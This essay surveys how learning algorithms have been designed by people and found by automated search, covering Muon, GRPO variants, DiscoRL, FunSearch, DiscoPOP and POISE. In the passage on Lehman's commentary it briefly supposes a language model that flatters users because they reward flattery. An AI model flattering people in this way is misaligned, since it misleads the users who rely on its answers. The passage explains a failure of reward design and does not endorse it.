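DeepSeek chose Muon, a human-designed optimiser that Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, for most of its weights. Muon makes use of the structure of a weight matrix, whereas Adam and Lion treat the matrix as a list of separate numbers.

Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, which is a rotation, then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation. The amounts of stretch are called singular values. In an ordinary update, a few of them are usually much larger than the rest, so the model learns quickly in a few directions and slowly in the others. Muon averages the gradients into a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, and uses the result to update the weights. This sets every singular value to about 1, so the update is about the same size in every direction.

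Computing U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead applies a polynomial several times, which changes each singular value s as follows:

s ← as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 for eight steps, then 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for two more. A singular value of 0.01 grows to 0.40 after three steps, and is 1.09 after eight and 1.0000 after ten. The first three coefficients appear to have been tuned numerically. They sum to 0.701, so one step would move a value of 1, the target, to 0.701, but they more than triple very small values at each step. The second set leaves a value of 1 unchanged and corrects the remaining error.

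People came up with the idea of equalising the singular values. The three coefficients, of five digits each, can hold about 50 bits. They can be tuned without training any models, and so without an outer loop, because the polynomial alone determines how quickly small values approach 1.

Researchers have continued to change the optimizer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports that Muon works better when it treats each attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) as a separate matrix. For a newly added group of parameters, DeepSeek replaced Adam with another new rule that stores only one number per parameter and performed better in its tests.

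### Comparing optimisers

The results for VeLO, Lion and Muon can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models, tasks and tuning budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a narrower, controlled comparison. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss, while Adam and AdamW were practically equal.

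Gundlach and colleagues then trained models from about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and found that SGD and AdamW improved at nearly the same rate, so their order did not change. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 55,000 times as large as the largest of these models, and the comparison depended on the settings. When they followed another group's recipe for SGD, they found it almost impossible to scale up training with batches of more than 128 sequences. They also cite work in which SGD comes much closer to Adam with the right settings. Part of the gap between two optimisers can therefore come from how well people tuned each one, and the same is true when one of the optimisers was found by search.

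### Where the efficiency gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They defined the gain from a new algorithm as f(C), where the new algorithm needs C / f(C) compute to match the old one trained with compute C. Then they removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time.

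| Change | Efficiency gain in a small model |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each sublayer instead of after | 1.87 |
| SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| One learning-rate schedule to another | Under 1.05 |

The gains from changes to activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicts a combined factor of 3.55, but reversing all four changes together lost only a factor of 1.33. Removing one part from a system designed around it makes that part look more important than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the original.

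These changes come nowhere near 22,000. Much larger gains appeared when the researchers compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM) at different scales. They fitted a curve to each:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)
LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Here 1.9 is the lowest loss that any model could reach on the data. Because the Transformer's exponent is larger, its advantage grows with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Dividing compute better between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. The first two changes, both made by people, account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

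The total is very uncertain because the fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP and extend over six orders of magnitude. If the difference between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller, with the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. A cruder test that also lets the losses at small scale shift gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The two large changes still accounted for most of the total in both tests.

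The curves also suggest one reason search contributed so little. They cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be ahead. That point is well outside the measured range, so the exact figure is unreliable, but an automated search that relied on small enough proxy runs could have rejected the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that, in research generally, the most valuable changes may look modest until someone tests them at a large scale.

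In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an extreme version of the finding is that capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms are then useless until there is enough compute to exploit them. The paper offers another interpretation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were looking for them while compute was growing quickly. With fixed compute budgets, they might have found others.

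### The share that came from search

SwiGLU is the only change in these tests that owes anything to automated search. If we give search all the credit for its gain of 1.17, its share of the total on a logarithmic scale is

log 1.17 / log 3,360 ≈ 1.9 per cent

Most of that credit belongs to the gate, though. In Shazeer's results, SwiGLU improves on plain GELU by 0.043, and adding Swish to a gate that had no activation function accounts for 0.012 of this, or 28 per cent. Counting only that part reduces the share to about 0.5 per cent. If Swish is instead compared with GELU in the gate, search contributed nothing measurable.

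The uncertainty in the total has little effect on the upper figure. That figure is 2.5 per cent with a total of 485, 1.5 per cent with 35,860, and only 5.5 per cent with 17, the lowest total. Overlap between the changes would lower all these figures.

The estimate's most serious limitation is that it covers designs but leaves out settings. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every kind of network before comparing them, so tuning helped the old and new algorithms alike and its benefit was not counted. Automated searches on small models can set such values, and a badly chosen learning rate can ruin a training run. The share credited to search would look much larger if the estimate compared tuned with untuned training.

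Gundlach and colleagues also left better datasets out of their total because the gain, which they put at no more than a factor of three, was so uncertain. Their study stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover Muon and DeepSeek's compressed attention, which people designed, or any faster code that language models have since found by search.

### Merit and habit

The audit counts what developers adopted, which may not be what works best. A component found by search could be excellent and still go unused because it is inconvenient, unfamiliar or missing from the standard software. Developers have good reason to be conservative when a single training run costs so much. DeepSeek, for example, kept one of its earlier training objectives unchanged because it had worked in the previous model, and scaled Muon's updates so it could reuse its AdamW settings.

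Swish probably caught on partly because it takes one line of code to try. SwiGLU may fall out of use for a similarly practical reason. *DeepSeek-V4* proposes replacing it with a function that takes less computation and needs no exponentials or divisions, because computing SwiGLU delays the surrounding matrix multiplications. The proposal is based on speed on current hardware rather than on how well SwiGLU helps a model learn.

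A controlled test can partly show whether developers choose a design because it works better or out of habit. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many proposed changes to the Transformer in the same code and tested them with the same settings. Most did not help, whether people or searches had produced them. SwiGLU and the GELU gate were among those that did, while the Evolved Transformer was in a group that generally performed poorly. This suggests that developers lost little by ignoring the Evolved Transformer.

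But the test was biased too. Many of the successful changes either were very small or came from the same codebase, and identical settings put any design that needed different ones at a disadvantage. Fedus and colleagues suspected that improvements depend heavily on implementation details. If so, a search result has to keep working in someone else's code before anyone can judge it fairly, and a small change like Swish does that more easily than a new architecture.

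By 2023 Google was using Lion, a learning rule found by automated search, to train the model that predicts which search advertisements people will click.

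## Reinforcement learning since 2024: hand-written rules in use and a rule found by machine

Lion and VeLO are rules for turning a gradient into a change of parameters. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to turn rewards into a gradient. For this, companies that train reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) have mostly used short, hand-written formulas. But in 2025 DeepMind published a reinforcement learning rule found by machine, and agents trained with it scored higher on Atari than agents trained with earlier hand-written rules.

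### GRPO, a rule without a critic

PPO normally estimates the advantage of each move with a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. If the policy is a language model, the critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek therefore used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. Shao and colleagues had introduced GRPO earlier in 2024 for a model that solves mathematics problems.

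Instead, the model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the advantage of answer i as

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four are right, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1, so a right answer counts for more when right answers are rare.

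The rest of the rule is close to PPO. GRPO maximises

J(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

where ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The last term, with weight β, penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that reinforcement learning started from.

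*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with rewards, explains that PPO keeps three sets of weights in memory (the policy, the reference model and the critic) and GRPO only two. But GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine correct steps and one slip, GRPO makes all ten less likely, just as the rule behind Karpathy's Pong agent discouraged good returns in lost games. GRPO needs many answers to average out these errors in credit, and the book notes that it often runs with far more samples per question than PPO. *SmartSnap* (2025) applies nearly the same rule, without the KL penalty, to agents that take many steps to carry out an instruction and get one reward for the whole attempt.

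### Repairs to GRPO

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often. A model that gets a question right 90 per cent of the time will get every answer right in 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent of groups of four. With 16 answers per group the figure falls to 19 per cent, but each group takes four times as much computation. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles the problem by storing recent answers with non-zero advantages and updating the model only once there are enough to fill a batch.

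That method resembles dynamic sampling, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025 as part of DAPO, a set of changes to GRPO. They also raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. With an upper limit of 0.2, a word with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining from an update once it reaches 0.012, so unusual ideas become more likely only slowly. They added their changes one at a time, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Dynamic sampling was added last and raised accuracy by 8 points, though the gain from each change might have been different in another order.

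Answer length causes a less obvious problem. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a version of GRPO that works word by word and divides each answer's total by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 words and the other has 1,000, each word of the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each word of the shorter one gets. The rule therefore favors long wrong answers over short ones. Liu and colleagues removed the division by length in a 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. In the four-answer example, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25.

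*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the division by length but uses a geometric mean. GRPO in effect takes the arithmetic mean over the words of an answer, so one word whose probability has changed a lot can dominate the result. If the ratios of new to old probability for four words are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the arithmetic mean is 2 and the geometric mean is about 1.5.

All these repairs came from people who noticed a fault, worked out its cause and changed a line or two of the formula. An automated search could have tried the same changes, since most of them just remove a term or alter a number. But someone had to notice, for example, that wrong answers were getting longer, and a search guided only by the final score would not have received that information.

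### Speed and ceiling

Most comparisons of such variants look at scores after a fixed amount of training, which can mislead if one recipe learns quickly and then stalls. In a 2025 study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem. They fitted the accuracy of each recipe with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

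where C is compute, R₀ the accuracy before training, A the ceiling and C_mid the compute at which half of the possible gain has arrived. B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose two recipes both start at 30 per cent, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 55 per cent and gets halfway there after 500 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 65 per cent but takes 2,000 hours to get halfway. The first leads by 42.5 to 37 per cent after 500 hours, but the second leads by 59 to 54 after 10,000. A search that relied on short proxy runs would wrongly choose the first, much as it might have rejected the Transformer in favour of the LSTM.

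Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found that recipes differ in their ceilings. Several much-discussed details, including how to average the loss and normalise the advantages, mainly affected how efficiently a recipe reached its ceiling and hardly changed the ceiling. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and correctly predicted its progress in a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The study was a large outer loop, but people ran it and chose its options from methods already published.

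### DreamerV3 and the search it avoids

Hand design can also make a search unnecessary. DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2025, two years after its first release. The agent learns a model of its environment and improves its policy using sequences that the model predicts. It used one fixed set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. It was also the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

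Different tasks usually call for different settings, partly because their rewards differ so much in size. DreamerV3 squeezes large numbers together with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln( |x| + 1 )

which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9. A thousandfold difference thus becomes a tenfold one, and the same learning rate can serve both. Several devices of this kind together replace a search that every user would otherwise have to repeat for every new task. An outer loop is most useful where nobody has found such a device.

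### How DiscoRL finds a rule

DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, leaves the learning rule itself to the outer loop. The rule is a neural network called the meta-network, and the search works as follows:

1. Give the meta-network random parameters.
2. Create a large population of agents, each playing its own copy of a game.
3. Let the meta-network read a short stretch of an agent's play and return targets for what the agent's network should have produced.
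4. Move the agent's parameters so that its outputs come closer to those targets.
5. After a number of such updates, measure how well the agents are doing, and use a meta-gradient to adjust the meta-network, which all the agents share.
6. Replace each agent with a new, untrained one at the end of its life, and continue.

An ordinary agent produces a policy and perhaps an estimate of future reward. An agent in DiscoRL also produces two lists of numbers: y(s), which depends on the situation, and z(s, a), which depends on the situation and a possible action. Nobody specified what these numbers should mean, and they acquire meaning only because the meta-network learns to set useful targets for them. The Learned Policy Gradient, the 2020 forerunner by Oh and colleagues, had only one such list.

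Like its forerunner, the meta-network reads each stretch of play backwards, so that the targets for a move can take account of what happened after it. Besides the agent's outputs, it receives the rewards and a signal that shows when a game has ended. Leaving out some detail, the agent minimises

L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux ]

where the hats mark the targets and D measures the distance between a target and the agent's current output. L_aux covers two further outputs whose meaning people did fix: an estimate of the value of each action and a prediction of the policy.

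The meta-gradient follows from the chain rule of calculus:

∇_η J = E[ (∇_η θ) (∇_θ J) ]

η is the parameters of the meta-network, and J is the reward the agents collect. The first factor describes how a small change to the rule would have changed the agent, and the second how that change in the agent would affect its reward. For example, suppose an agent has a single parameter θ that starts at 0, and the rule adds η to it at every update. After three updates θ = 3η, so raising η by 0.01 raises θ by 0.03. If the reward rises by 0.2 for each unit of θ, the meta-gradient is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the outer loop should increase η. DiscoRL makes the same calculation for all the parameters of the meta-network at once. This takes a lot of memory because the computer has to trace the effect of the rule through a series of updates to a whole network. The team developed several techniques to make this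 manageable for hundreds of agents in parallel.

### Results on games it had and had not seen

The team ran the search twice. The first run used the 57 standard Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. The second run added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. It used 103 environments in total and produced Disco103.

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
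|---|---|---|
| Environments in the search | 57 | 103 |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| Processor cores (TPUv3) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Duration | 64 hours | 60 hours |
| Core-hours | 65,536 | 122,880 |

Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a digest of the *Nature* paper. For this measure, researchers rescale the score in each game so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 1, then drop the best and worst quarters of the results and average the rest. This keeps a few games with enormous scores from distorting the figure. The typical score was therefore nearly 14 times as far above random play as the human's. Disco57 outscored every published hand-written rule, including the one in MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, and ran faster than MuZero.

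The search had improved the rule on these same games, so the result could partly reflect meta-overfitting. The other benchmarks are better evidence. Without further search, Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen and did respectably on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, it reached a score that would have placed third in a 2021 competition, without the hand-made subtasks or extra rewards that can help an agent.

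Disco103 was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero's results on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Some of its improvement on ProcGen is unsurprising because ProcGen was now part of the search, but Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were new to both rules. Disco103 also used a different amount of compute from Disco57, so the two runs alone can't show how much of the gain came from more varied environments. Oh and colleagues report that the rule improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the amount of experience. It also worked for agents with many more parameters than those in the search.

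The researchers also found that y and z often jumped shortly before an important event, such as a large reward, and contained information about how random the agent's future play would be. They also responded to different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate did. So the search had found something to predict besides future reward, although nobody has fully explained what it is.

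The search for Disco103 used little compute by the standards of language models. Even if we count each core as a full processor, it took about 4 per cent of VeLO's 2.9 million chip-hours and 0.14 per cent of the 86 million hours estimated for GPT-4.5. ScaleRL's largest single run took a similar number of hours, but on newer and much faster processors.

### Learning from part of a lifetime

Byrnes's argument about slow runs suggests that a search of this size should achieve very little. The search found its best rule for Atari after about 600 million steps per game, or roughly 34 billion steps in all. The longest agent runs lasted 200 million steps. A search that used only final scores would have had to run each candidate rule for that long in each of the 57 games, so 34 billion steps would have been enough to test only three candidates. Choosing the best of three supplies log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits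 of information, and three random rules would almost certainly all be useless.

The meta-gradient extracts far more from the same experience because the outer loop can improve the rule before an agent's lifetime ends. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reran the discovery procedure on a small scale, with 280 fresh steps of play in each batch. At that rate, an agent that lives for a million steps updates its parameters about 3,600 times, and the outer loop can use any short series of those updates to work out how to improve the rule. Each meta-gradient also contains a number for every parameter of the rule, and the Learned Policy Gradient had around 200,000 parameters.

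These numbers are noisy and depend on one another, so they can't be added up as bits. But even a modest total would exceed Byrnes's estimate of a few dozen to a few hundred bits. If DiscoRL's meta-network is about the size of its forerunner and only one parameter in a hundred holds one useful bit, the search supplied 2,000 bits. I think DiscoRL therefore refutes the general form of the argument about slow runs. The argument still applies to searches that get only a score from each run, but not to those where people can trace the learning rule's effect through the learner's updates.

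*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* points out that researchers usually cut off the meta-gradient calculation after a limited number of updates, since the gradients can otherwise explode or vanish, and that this introduces a bias. Changes that help within the next few updates get full credit, but those that help only much later, such as a habit of exploring widely, may get little or none. The paper also cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which evolution, which can evaluate a rule over a whole lifetime of learning, often found better rules than meta-gradients did.

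### What people still designed

| Part of DiscoRL | What people decided | What the search decided |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its network and list of outputs | – |
| Predictions y and z | That they exist, and their size | What they mean |
| Value estimate and policy prediction | What they mean | – |
| Update | Outputs move towards targets | The targets |
| Meta-network | Its architecture and inputs | Its parameters |
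| Outer loop | The games, lifetimes and meta-gradient | – |

Some of the human decisions are easy to miss. In Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, a description of Disco103's value estimate includes a formula that compresses large numbers, much like DreamerV3's symlog:

f(x) = sign(x) · ( √(|x| + 1) − 1 ) + 0.001x

This turns 1 into 0.42 and 1,000 into 31.6. People had found this kind of solution before the search began, so the search did not need to discover it.

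The outer loop also has to estimate how a change in an agent would affect the agent's reward, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. So the system still uses a hand-written method at the top level to supply the signal that improves the rule found by machine.

DiscoRL passes the test for extreme search if we apply the test only to the learning rule. The outer loop set the rule's parameters, and the researchers had to run experiments afterwards to learn what the rule's predictions meant. The answer is less clear if we apply the test to the whole learning algorithm, including the architecture and the handling of data, because people supplied and understood most of the structure in the table.

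Lehman's commentary in *Nature*, which drew attention to this structure, raised two further doubts. A meta-gradient improves a rule through many small steps, each justified by better scores. Lehman thought this unlikely to produce endless innovation because it involves neither insight nor a broad exploration of different ideas. He also noted that some of the hardest problems in reinforcement learning lie outside the learning rule. If a language model flatters its users because they reward flattery, its reward function is bad, and a better rule would only make it flatter them more effectively. Even so, he thought AI would probably play a growing part in designing AI algorithms.

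### Disco103 in other hands

DeepMind released the parameters of Disco103, which let outsiders test it under conditions its makers had not chosen, and their results so far have been mixed.

Gaspard tested whether a search needs human-designed games by replacing them with 16 games whose rules came from random neural networks. The search started from a random meta-network and covered 224.8 million steps, about 1/150 of the experience behind Disco57, in around 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule trained better agents than the untrained meta-network on all 26 games in the study, including four random and six human-designed games not used in the search. To that extent, the discovery procedure works outside DeepMind and with very little compute, but DQN did better than the discovered rule on most of the games.

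The comparison on human-designed games also included Disco103. The figures are average scores of five agents after four million steps, and higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
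| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost to a hand-written method from 2013 on four games out of six, including two Atari games used in the search that found it. However, the conditions were very different from DeepMind's. The agents were small networks that read the Atari console's 128 bytes of memory instead of its screen, and they trained for a fiftieth as many steps. A machine-made rule also still has hyperparameters that people have to set. All the agents under Disco103 used a learning rate of 0.01. In Luo's tests on a simple ball-catching game, lowering this rate to 0.0003 improved the final score from 0.974 to 0.995, although the agent took several times as long to reach it.

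Luo also studied Disco103's internal memory, which lasts from one update to the next throughout an agent's life. When he scaled the rewards in the ball-catching game, agents learned well with anything from a thousandth to a thousand times the usual reward. When he also erased the memory after every update, they learned well only with rewards of the usual size or larger. The search had apparently produced a way of adapting to small rewards, in addition to the compression that people had built in. On a harder game, Breakout, erasing the memory made no such difference.

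Luo also found that an apparent advantage of Disco103, the discovered rule, came from the data handling around it. When he reversed the controls halfway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, leading by 0.516 on his measure. But DQN had been learning from a larger store of old play, most of it from before the switch. DQN led by 0.090 when both methods had stores of the same size, and by 0.315 when its store was emptied at the switch.

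In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 with teammates that were also learning, a condition absent from the search that produced it. They compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a short navigation task, teams with a Disco103 agent improved by 1.07 points, but the trained agent did 0.12 points worse than before training when paired with its original, untrained partner, so the apparent progress had come from the partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO. It also did better with unfamiliar partners in a small kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, where its agents scored 10.0 and MAPPO's scored 3.0, down from 18.5 with their own partners. Luo and Li describe their findings as laws, which seems premature for a handful of small tasks, but a rule found on single-player games was at least usable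 in a setting its designers had not planned for.

### The distance to language models

None of these tests trained a language model, and DiscoRL's design would probably make that hard. The rule needs a separate list of predictions z for every possible action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, but a language model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. If each list held 600 numbers, as the main prediction list does in Gaspard's version, the model would have to produce 60 million numbers for every token it wrote.

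Rewards also come much later. In Gaspard's version, the rule processes play in stretches of 28 steps. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens and then gets a single reward, information about that reward would have to pass back through more than 350 such stretches via the agent's predictions. GRPO avoids this by giving every token the same credit at once, which is crude but takes only a few lines of code and needs no additional network.

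For now, the machine-found rule is strongest on games, and reasoning models are trained with short, hand-written rules. In principle, nothing limits the search method to games. A team could redesign the meta-network's inputs and outputs for language and repeat the search with small language models as the agents. Oh and colleagues say that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in the future.

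### Other ways to search for a rule

Meta-gradients are one way to find a learning rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared several methods on the same targets. These targets included a replacement for PPO's limit on policy changes and optimisers of varying complexity. They trained neural networks as rules, mostly by evolution, and distilled those networks by training a second network or fitting a formula to imitate them. They also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose rules as code.

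The language model proposed and tested only tens of candidates, whereas the search that found Lion evaluated 30,000 in a single run. The language model's replacement for PPO's limit did worst on the tasks used in the search but best on new ones, probably because it stayed close to PPO, which already worked on many tasks. For a simple optimiser, the language model was clearly the best method.

Results were mixed on OPEN, an optimiser whose many inputs include how long training has lasted and whether the unit a parameter feeds into has stopped responding. The language model failed badly on the version of OPEN without a memory, and many of the programs it wrote produced errors. It did well on the version with a memory, where its proposal beat the trained network on new tasks. But that proposal was almost the same as Adam, which the search had started from, and it benefited from a learning rate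 tuned separately for each task. The researchers couldn't use the language model for the Learned Policy Gradient, because there was no hand-written rule of that form for it to start from.

Distilling a network into a formula rarely helped and became impractical with many inputs. Distilling it into another network of the same size sometimes made the rule work better on new tasks and required no extra play. Goldie, Wang and colleagues concluded that training a neural network was still the best method for rules with many inputs, while a language model was usually the better choice if a good starting point existed. They ran each search only once because of the computing it required, so some differences may be due to luck.

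The choice of method also affects what people can learn from the result. Researchers need a study like Luo's to find out why a rule with 200,000 parameters works. A language model returns a program with an explanation in plain English, and researchers can read, correct and reuse the program even if the explanation is wrong. Lehman thought most researchers already favoured language models for this work. In October 2026, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used one in *RLDiscover* to rewrite the code of DQN and PPO.

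## Language models as authors of learning algorithms, 2023 to 2026

RLDiscover is one of a family of searches in which a language model proposes the candidates, writing each one as a program. The model has been trained on many of the published papers and programs about learning algorithms, so most of its candidates at least resemble something that works. AutoML-Zero used random mutation, which doesn't draw on this earlier work, and almost all the programs in its search space were useless.

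The difference is largest for reinforcement learning, where the parts of a training program depend closely on one another. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) note that even a small random edit can cut off data that another part of the program needs, so they have a language model rewrite one coherent component at a time. When most candidate programs execute successfully, a search needs far fewer of them and can give each a full training run.

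### One pass through the loop

The pattern became widely known through FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They built it for mathematics, but later systems apply much the same loop to learning algorithms:

1. Draw two earlier programs from a database, favouring those that are short and have high scores.
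2. Put them in a prompt, the weaker one labelled version 0 and the stronger one version 1, followed by the first line of an unwritten version 2.
3. Let the language model write version 2.
4. Run the new program and score it. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
5. Store it with its score, and start again.

FunSearch divides its database of programs into separate populations. It periodically empties the worse half of them and restarts each with a copy of a good program from one of the others. Without these measures, the descendants of one early success could crowd out all other programs.

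One of the problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points on a grid, with three values for each coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a short program that repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line, and FunSearch wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. After about a million samples from the language model, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The researchers say that results improved when they wrote the fixed part themselves, even though it ruled out some programs, because the model no longer used samples on reproducing known structure.

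A million samples were practical because ordinary processors could score the programs. Scoring a learning algorithm in step 4 requires a training run, so the later searches used far fewer candidates.

### A loss for learning from preferences

After its first training on text, a language model usually goes through a stage in which it learns from comparisons. For each prompt there are two answers, and someone has marked one as better. Let x measure how much more the model has come to favour the better answer than it did before this stage. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises the logistic loss

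L(x) = log(1 + e^(−x))

which is large when the model favours the wrong answer and shrinks towards zero as x grows.

Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, searched for a better loss by repeatedly giving a language model the scores of its earlier proposals and asking for another. As *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the search could replace DPO's loss with any function the model could write as code, and it tested candidates directly on the final task instead of on a proxy. The best result, DiscoPOP, blends two known losses:

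L(x) = (1 − w) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + w · e^(−x), where w = σ(x / 0.05)

The weight w jumps from near 0 to near 1 as x passes zero. The loss is the logistic loss, 1.31, at x = −1, where the model clearly favours the wrong answer, and the exponential loss, 0.37, at x = 1, where it clearly favours the right one.

DiscoPOP blends two familiar losses, but the result has an unusual bump. The loss rises from 0.79 at x = −0.12 to 0.88 at x = 0.07 before falling again. For a pair of answers in that range, gradient descent pushes the model slightly towards the worse answer. People normally choose convex losses, which have no such bump, so a human designer would probably have removed it. Lu and colleagues report that DiscoPOP performed as well as the best existing methods and also worked on tasks outside the search. The bump may help, or it may be a harmless accident of the blend.

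### Searching for variants of GRPO

In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a language model change most of the reinforcement learning rule that trains a reasoning model, whereas DiscoPOP changed a single function. Their system, POISE, starts from GRPO. For each candidate, Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a proposal and its code, checks that the two match, and, after training, uses the training curves to explain the result. POISE archives these explanations to inform later proposals. The search covered GRPO and 63 variants, each used to train a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

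The best variant raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. It includes a fix called validity masking, which deals with answers that break the required format. Suppose a malformed answer gets a reward of −1, a well-formed but wrong one 0, and a right one 1. In a group of three malformed answers and one wrong one, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, as much as the only right answer received in the earlier four-answer example. Validity masking computes the mean from well-formed answers alone, so the wrong answer's advantage drops to zero. A program found and fixed this fault, which is the kind that people found in GRPO by watching it train.

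The size of the gain is less certain. On AIME25, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13, or from 26.7 to 43.3 per cent. AIME25 has a weight of 0.2 in the overall score, so these five extra problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. Scores fell very slightly on two of the six tests. The search also used the overall score to choose which variants to develop, so some of the winner's lead is probably luck from picking the best of 64 noisy results.

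The other main ingredient shows that the explanation that comes with a result can be wrong, and that a readable formula lets anyone check it in a minute. POISE credits "analytic-variance scaling", which divides advantages by √(m₂ − m²), where m is the group's mean reward and m₂ is the mean of the squared rewards. By a standard identity, this is exactly the group's standard deviation, which GRPO already used. The new formula differs only in how it treats values near zero. It replaced a different scaling in the variant's immediate parent, so the search had partly returned to its starting point. The improvement over GRPO must come from something else, such as the stricter format rules introduced at the same time, or from chance.

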